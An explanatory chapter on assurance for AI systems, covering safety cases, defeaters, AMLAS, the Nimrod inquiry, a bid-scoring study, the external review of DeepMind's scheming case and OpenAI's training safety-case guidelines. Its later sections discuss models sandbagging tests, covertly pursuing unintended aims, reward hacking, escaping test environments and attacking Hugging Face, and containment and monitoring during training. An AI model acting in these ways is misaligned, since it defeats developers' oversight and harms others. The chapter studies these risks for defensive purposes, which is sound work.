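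Human reviewers may gain little from seeing the AI's review first. In a controlled experiment, Tufano and colleagues had 29 developers review programs containing planted issues, some of whom started from a GPT-4 review. Those with the AI review concentrated on the parts of the code it mentioned. They found more minor issues but no additional serious ones, and saved no time. Even a review that listed every planted issue saved no time, because the developers still had to check each comment.

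**Staged release with rollback** limits the harm from defects that reviewers miss. The company installs the new version on perhaps 1% of its servers, watches for errors, and then extends it to 10% and finally to all. If errors rise at any stage, it restores the old version. On a busy service, even a defect that causes one failure in 10,000 requests will usually appear quickly.

The method doesn't require anyone to understand the code, but it finds only defects that appear under the conditions of the trial and that the monitoring can detect. Microsoft's defect appeared only under a combination of load and hardware that did not occur for months. Rollback also becomes harder with time, because later changes may depend on the faulty one. A company that merges 100 changes a week has about 1,300 later changes to consider after three months, and one that merges 310 has about 4,000. A rollback cannot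 recall a batch of medicine that faulty code has already passed, so people should review changes in full before release if a rollback could not undo their effects.

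## What a safety case can and cannot show

Failure rates, monitor coverage and reviewers' detection rates are separate pieces of evidence, and somebody has to argue that together they justify using an AI component. In many safety-critical industries, developers do this in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. It adds no data, but it shows reviewers what the conclusion depends on.

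### Claims, argument and evidence for one component

Many safety cases follow a format called Claims, Arguments, Evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about a particular object. Evidence, such as a test report, establishes facts, and an argument is the rule that leads from the evidence to the claim.

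Suppose a drug maker claims that its neural network is safe enough to look for cracked vials on one filling line. That top claim depends on five others:

| Claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Missing up to 1 in 100 cracked vials is safe enough | Records of how often vials crack and how many cracks a later leak test catches | The leak test misses the same hairline cracks |
| The test vials resemble those on the line | A comparison with a year of rejected vials | The rejects include only cracks that somebody found |
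| The test labels are right | Two inspectors examined every vial under a microscope | The second inspector could see the first one's label |
| The network misses fewer than 1 in 100 such vials | It missed none of 300 | 90 of the 300 photographs show the same vial |
| The line runs the tested version under the tested conditions | Version records and lamp checks | A technician has fitted a brighter lamp |

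In the safety case's argument, the miss rate measured in the test should carry over to the production line if the test vials resemble the real ones and are labeled correctly. That rate still applies today if the network version and operating conditions have not changed since the test. If the rate is safe enough, so is the network.

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim. It may contradict the claim, discredit the evidence or show that the evidence doesn't support the claim. If 90 of the photographs show the same vial, the test covered only 211 vials, and the zero-failure rule supports a miss rate below about 1.4% rather than 1%. The manufacturer can remove this defeater by testing 89 more cracked vials without a miss. It can't fully remove the doubt about cracks nobody has ever found, so it has to describe the remaining risk and explain why it is acceptable. A case that answers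 every listed defeater can still be wrong, because the list may omit a decisive one.

### How doubt adds up

Suppose the manufacturer's safety manager is 95% sure of each of the five claims, and the argument depends on all of them. If the doubts are independent, the chance that all five claims are true is 0.95⁵, or 77%. At worst, no two claims are false in the same circumstances, so the five doubts of 5% add up to 25% and the chance is 75%. The manager could be 95% sure of all five together only if they were all false in exactly the same circumstances.

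| Necessary claims | Confidence in each | All true, if independent | All true, at worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 77% | 75% |
| 5 | 99% | 95% | 95% |
| 20 | 95% | 36% | 0% |
| 20 | 99% | 82% | 80% |

The network might be good enough even if some labels are wrong, although the safety case would not have shown that it is. The missing 23% in the top row is therefore not the chance that the network is dangerous.

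Splitting one claim into five lowers the total, so this arithmetic seems to penalise detail. But an assessor who gives a single broad claim 95% has often not looked at its parts. The percentages are also mostly judgement, so it would be a mistake to read 77% as a measurement. It is more useful as a warning that a case which depends on five fairly convincing claims is much less convincing than any one of them.

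### York's method for learned components

AMLAS, the University of York's process for machine learning components, helps a team build such a case while it develops the model. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues set out its six stages in 2021. For the vial network, the work would go roughly as follows:

1. **Scoping.** The team takes the safety requirement that the wider system analysis has assigned to the network, and describes where the network will work.
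2. **Safety requirements.** It turns this into something testable, such as a maximum miss rate under stated lighting and for stated types of glass.
3. **Data.** It justifies why the images are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, and keeps a set for verification away from the model's developers.
4. **Learning.** It explains its choice of model and training method.
5. **Verification.** People independent of the developers test the model against the requirements.
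6. **Deployment.** The team tests the network on the filling line and plans how to log its errors in use.

If the network misses too many hairline cracks during verification, the team may have to go back and collect more images of them. AMLAS has steps similar to those in EASA's learning assurance, but it also supplies a template argument for each stage. The team fills in the template with its own claims and evidence, and a reviewer can see any gaps.

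AMLAS starts from the requirement produced by the system analysis. The insulin model could pass all six stages and still propose a full dose for a patient whose meal never arrived, because the error is in the meal record, which comes from outside the model. York's separate process for whole systems covers this kind of problem.

### The Nimrod review

A safety case can have all the right sections and still fail. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably reached a hot air duct. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had prepared the aircraft's safety case between 2001 and 2005, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser.

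*The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of the official inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that the safety case was the best chance to find the design flaws behind the accident. The people preparing it had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so the work became a paperwork exercise. BAE Systems presented its part as finished while about 40% of the hazards were still marked open and another 30% were unclassified.

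The record of safe flying was evidence about accidents in general, but it could not show that fuel would never reach the duct. The people preparing the safety case used that record as a reason not to look hard. Haddon-Cave recommended calling safety cases "risk cases" and keeping them short and easy to understand. An AI developer who starts from "millions of people use this model without trouble" risks making the same mistake.

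### Whether agreement shows that AI review is correct

Lee and colleagues, mostly at Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, apply their method to a pilot system for scoring bids for government contracts. Normally two officials score each bid separately and settle any differences by discussion or through a third person. The pilot replaced one official with GPT-4o, which received the bid and the scoring rules in its prompt. Lee and colleagues claim that the new process is at least as safe, fair and reliable as the old one.

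Nobody has a list of correct scores for bids, so Lee and colleagues compared how often reviewers disagreed. On 200 synthetic bids, pairs of people disagreed 3.0% of the time, and pairs of one person and the AI 2.8%. Lee and colleagues had set a limit of 5%, and concluded that the government could safely adopt the AI-based process.

They use the 2.8% both as the inconsistency rate and as the difference they compare with the limit, but the actual difference is −0.2 percentage points. If the limit for the difference is 5 percentage points, it is very loose, because the AI pairs could be inconsistent on 8% of bids and still pass. The sample is also small. If we treat the two kinds of pair as separate samples of 200 bids, the AI pairs could plausibly be up to about 2.6 points worse, which would make them nearly twice as inconsistent as the human pairs.

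A larger sample would not solve the main problem, which is that two reviewers can agree and both be wrong. Suppose each bid gets a simple yes or no. If the person errs on a share h of bids, the AI on a share a, and both on a share b, then

share of bids on which they disagree = h + a − 2b

The two disagree on 2.8% of bids if each errs on 1.4% and never on the same one, and every error then comes up for discussion. They also disagree on 2.8% if each errs on 11.4% and they make the same error on 10%, but then nobody notices the shared errors.

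The trial also differed from the intended use because its reviewers assessed the bids independently, whereas the system is supposed to assist the remaining official with assessments and justifications. An official who reads those first will probably agree with the AI more often because of automation bias, so the consistency score will improve even if the decisions get worse.

The study gives some evidence that the AI pairs were about as consistent as the human pairs, but it does not show that their decisions were correct. Because the bids were synthetic, the researchers could have partly tested correctness by planting errors, such as a missing licence or a total that does not add up, and counting how many each pair caught.

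### An outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The top claim is that the model lacks the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The argument is that a model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled person and situational awareness (an understanding of its own circumstances) to cause such harm, and that tests suggest Gemini lacks one or the other.

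*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review by six people, each working about one day a week for three months. The authors come from Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, SaferAI, and City St George's, University of London. They used Assurance 2.0, which Bloomfield helped to develop. Under this method, a case is finished only when no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion.

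The reviewers first read the case separately and noted their concerns. They then checked its scope and logic, listed defeaters for every step, worked out how the model could cause severe harm, and weighed the evidence. They tried to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the developer's tendency to look for supporting evidence. Finally, they wrote counter-cases, structured arguments against important parts of the original. DeepMind clarified its top claim at the start and could comment on a draft at the end, but otherwise had little contact with the reviewers.

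A safety case that needs only one of two conditions to hold can seem strong. An assessor who is 90% sure that a model lacks stealth and 90% sure that it lacks awareness can be 99% sure that it lacks at least one if the doubts are independent, but possibly only 90% sure otherwise. The doubts may be linked, because a model that deliberately did badly in tests would appear to lack both abilities, and Barrett and colleagues found no proof that this had not happened. They judged that the test results moderately support narrow claims about the tested tasks, but only weakly support the claim that the model lacks these abilities in use. They gave no percentages in their main text because the figures would have been highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped.

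They also challenged DeepMind's premise that people under normal oversight cannot cause severe harm. One of their examples is a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, which crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024 and involved no stealth. Another, a software error that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012, falls below their own $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm. Both were accidents, so DeepMind could reply that its case concerns only covert action, but its conclusion would then be narrower than the wording of its top claim.

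One counter-case concerns human oversight. DeepMind compared the model with employees and noted that ordinary supervision has mostly kept them from doing great damage. Barrett and colleagues object that the case never specifies what the supervision consists of. They add that AI systems can work faster and on a larger scale, make the same mistake in many places at once, and produce more output than people can review. Without a measured detection rate, this part of the argument rests on the comparison with employees.

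A safety case is also limited if it relies on product tests alone, because a test describes a model at one moment. A capability test cannot reveal, for example, how executives will respond to a warning. In aviation, nuclear power and medicine, developers have to provide evidence about their process and organisation as well. According to *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times report in DT Next, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not monitoring new models properly during testing. The executives replied that testing had to go ahead quickly to keep the release on schedule. Months later, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI says that it takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for them.

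David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, blamed the company's culture rather than a missing rule when he left (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). OpenAI says it keeps strengthening its practices.

Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it as research. They applied the stricter standard for a deployment decision, which may be unfair to a research paper. They also praised DeepMind for publishing its tests and some of its own defeaters. Without these, outsiders could not have reviewed the argument in this detail.

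### Updating the case with each version

A safety case for one version of a model goes out of date when the developer changes the model. Lee and colleagues propose a pattern whose top claim is that the system remains acceptably safe after a particular update. The developer supports this claim with a verified procedure for updates and rollback, a comparison with the previous version, ongoing measurements that stay within limits set in advance, and a record of who approved the revised case.

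One running measurement for the vial network could be the share of known cracked vials it catches each shift. If that share fell below the limit, software could mark the claim about the miss rate as doubtful, along with every claim that depends on it.

The comparison in the pattern requires "no statistically significant degradation", which a developer can meet by running too few tests to detect a loss. The developer should instead have to show that any loss is smaller than a stated margin, as the FDA requires in its change control plans.

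Lee and colleagues also imagine shared tools. A "builder" would update the safety case after each test, a "validator" would help regulators check it, and a "registry" would store approved versions. They acknowledge that the volume of live data could be overwhelming and that revising an argument automatically is hard. Software can update a miss rate, but it can't easily detect that the factory's new glass makes the whole test set irrelevant.

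Some changes are foreseeable because developers are trying to make them. DeepMind's safety case depends on Gemini lacking certain abilities, and Barrett and colleagues point out that some of these abilities make a model more useful. They therefore want each safety case to state how long it is valid and what observation would invalidate it.

### Language models as reviewers of safety cases

Frequent updates would also require frequent review, and researchers have tried using language models for part of that work. In an early experiment, *CoDefeater*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2024) asked language models to find defeaters in the safety arguments for two systems. The models found some that experts had already identified and suggested plausible new ones. The researchers intended the models to help analysts rather than replace them.

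Plausible doubts are easy to generate, so the number raised is a poor measure of success. Planting known flaws in sound cases and seeing how many are found would be a better test, as it is for human reviewers. The flaws should include missing evidence, because a reviewer who checks only what the case includes would have accepted much of the Nimrod case.

### Safety cases before training continues

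Most safety cases support a decision to put a system into use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers of the most advanced models should also be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, which includes training it. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI took up the idea in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and doubts that it can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

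A safety case for releasing a model covers a finished system that testers can examine, but a safety case for continuing to train has to cover versions that do not exist yet. Its evidence comes from earlier versions and smaller runs. In August, OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Such an argument is weakest where it applies results from small runs to larger ones, since OpenAI itself expects new complexity at each level of capability.

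The case also has to show that the developer can contain a model whose behaviour it does not yet trust. OpenAI explains in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it relies more on isolation and monitoring during training, and more on alignment and controls around the model after release. It trains frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to break out. The obvious defeater is that the model at the end of a run may be more capable than any model that tested the barriers.

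Containment has to last until somebody stops the run. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. For likely violations of critical security boundaries, its staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The barriers may therefore have to hold for an hour, plus the time the monitors take to detect the problem, against a model that is already trying to get past them.

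Finally, the developer has to show that **training does not reward the wrong behaviour**. A model may get a high score by exploiting a flaw in its test environment, and each success makes it more likely to do so again. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the proposed remedies, which include having people and AI agents check the training tasks and penalising models that exploit them. OpenAI also wants developers to store records of the agents' activity where nobody can alter them, so investigators can trust them after an incident. The guidelines do not cover deployment, where a developer also has to deal with users' mistakes and deliberate misuse.

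### Who can reject the training case

Under the guidelines, someone from another team writes a dissenting report on each case, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including a research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each can veto the run. Bu Shuqing, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (2026), adds that a new finding that could invalidate the case, such as a security hole, should trigger a plan to pause all affected runs.

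The dissenting report serves much the same purpose as the counter-cases in the DeepMind review, and it comes before the decision. But its author works for the company that wants to continue. The three vetoes are also less independent than they look, because all three leaders read the same document.

By November OpenAI had reported introducing safety cases and had signed agreements with four outside assessors. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), describes the plans of one, Apollo Research, which will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They will assess claims about, for example, whether training gave models a reason to subvert their developers' controls. This is far more access than DeepMind's reviewers had, though Mowshowitz argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised. OpenAI may also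 ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its published reports, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions.

In an earlier post, *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomed the guidelines but doubted that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries about listing risks one by one. This objection is fair, because a safety case must also argue that the measures are enough together, and that argument holds only if no serious risk has been overlooked.

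It also has to be clear when a developer must produce a safety case. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders want companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set capability threshold. They would base the thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and other tests. OpenAI calculates its published perplexity figures with internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them, and its chief scientist accepts that the figures are hard to compare between companies. A regulator would need a measurement it could repeat itself before it could enforce such a threshold.
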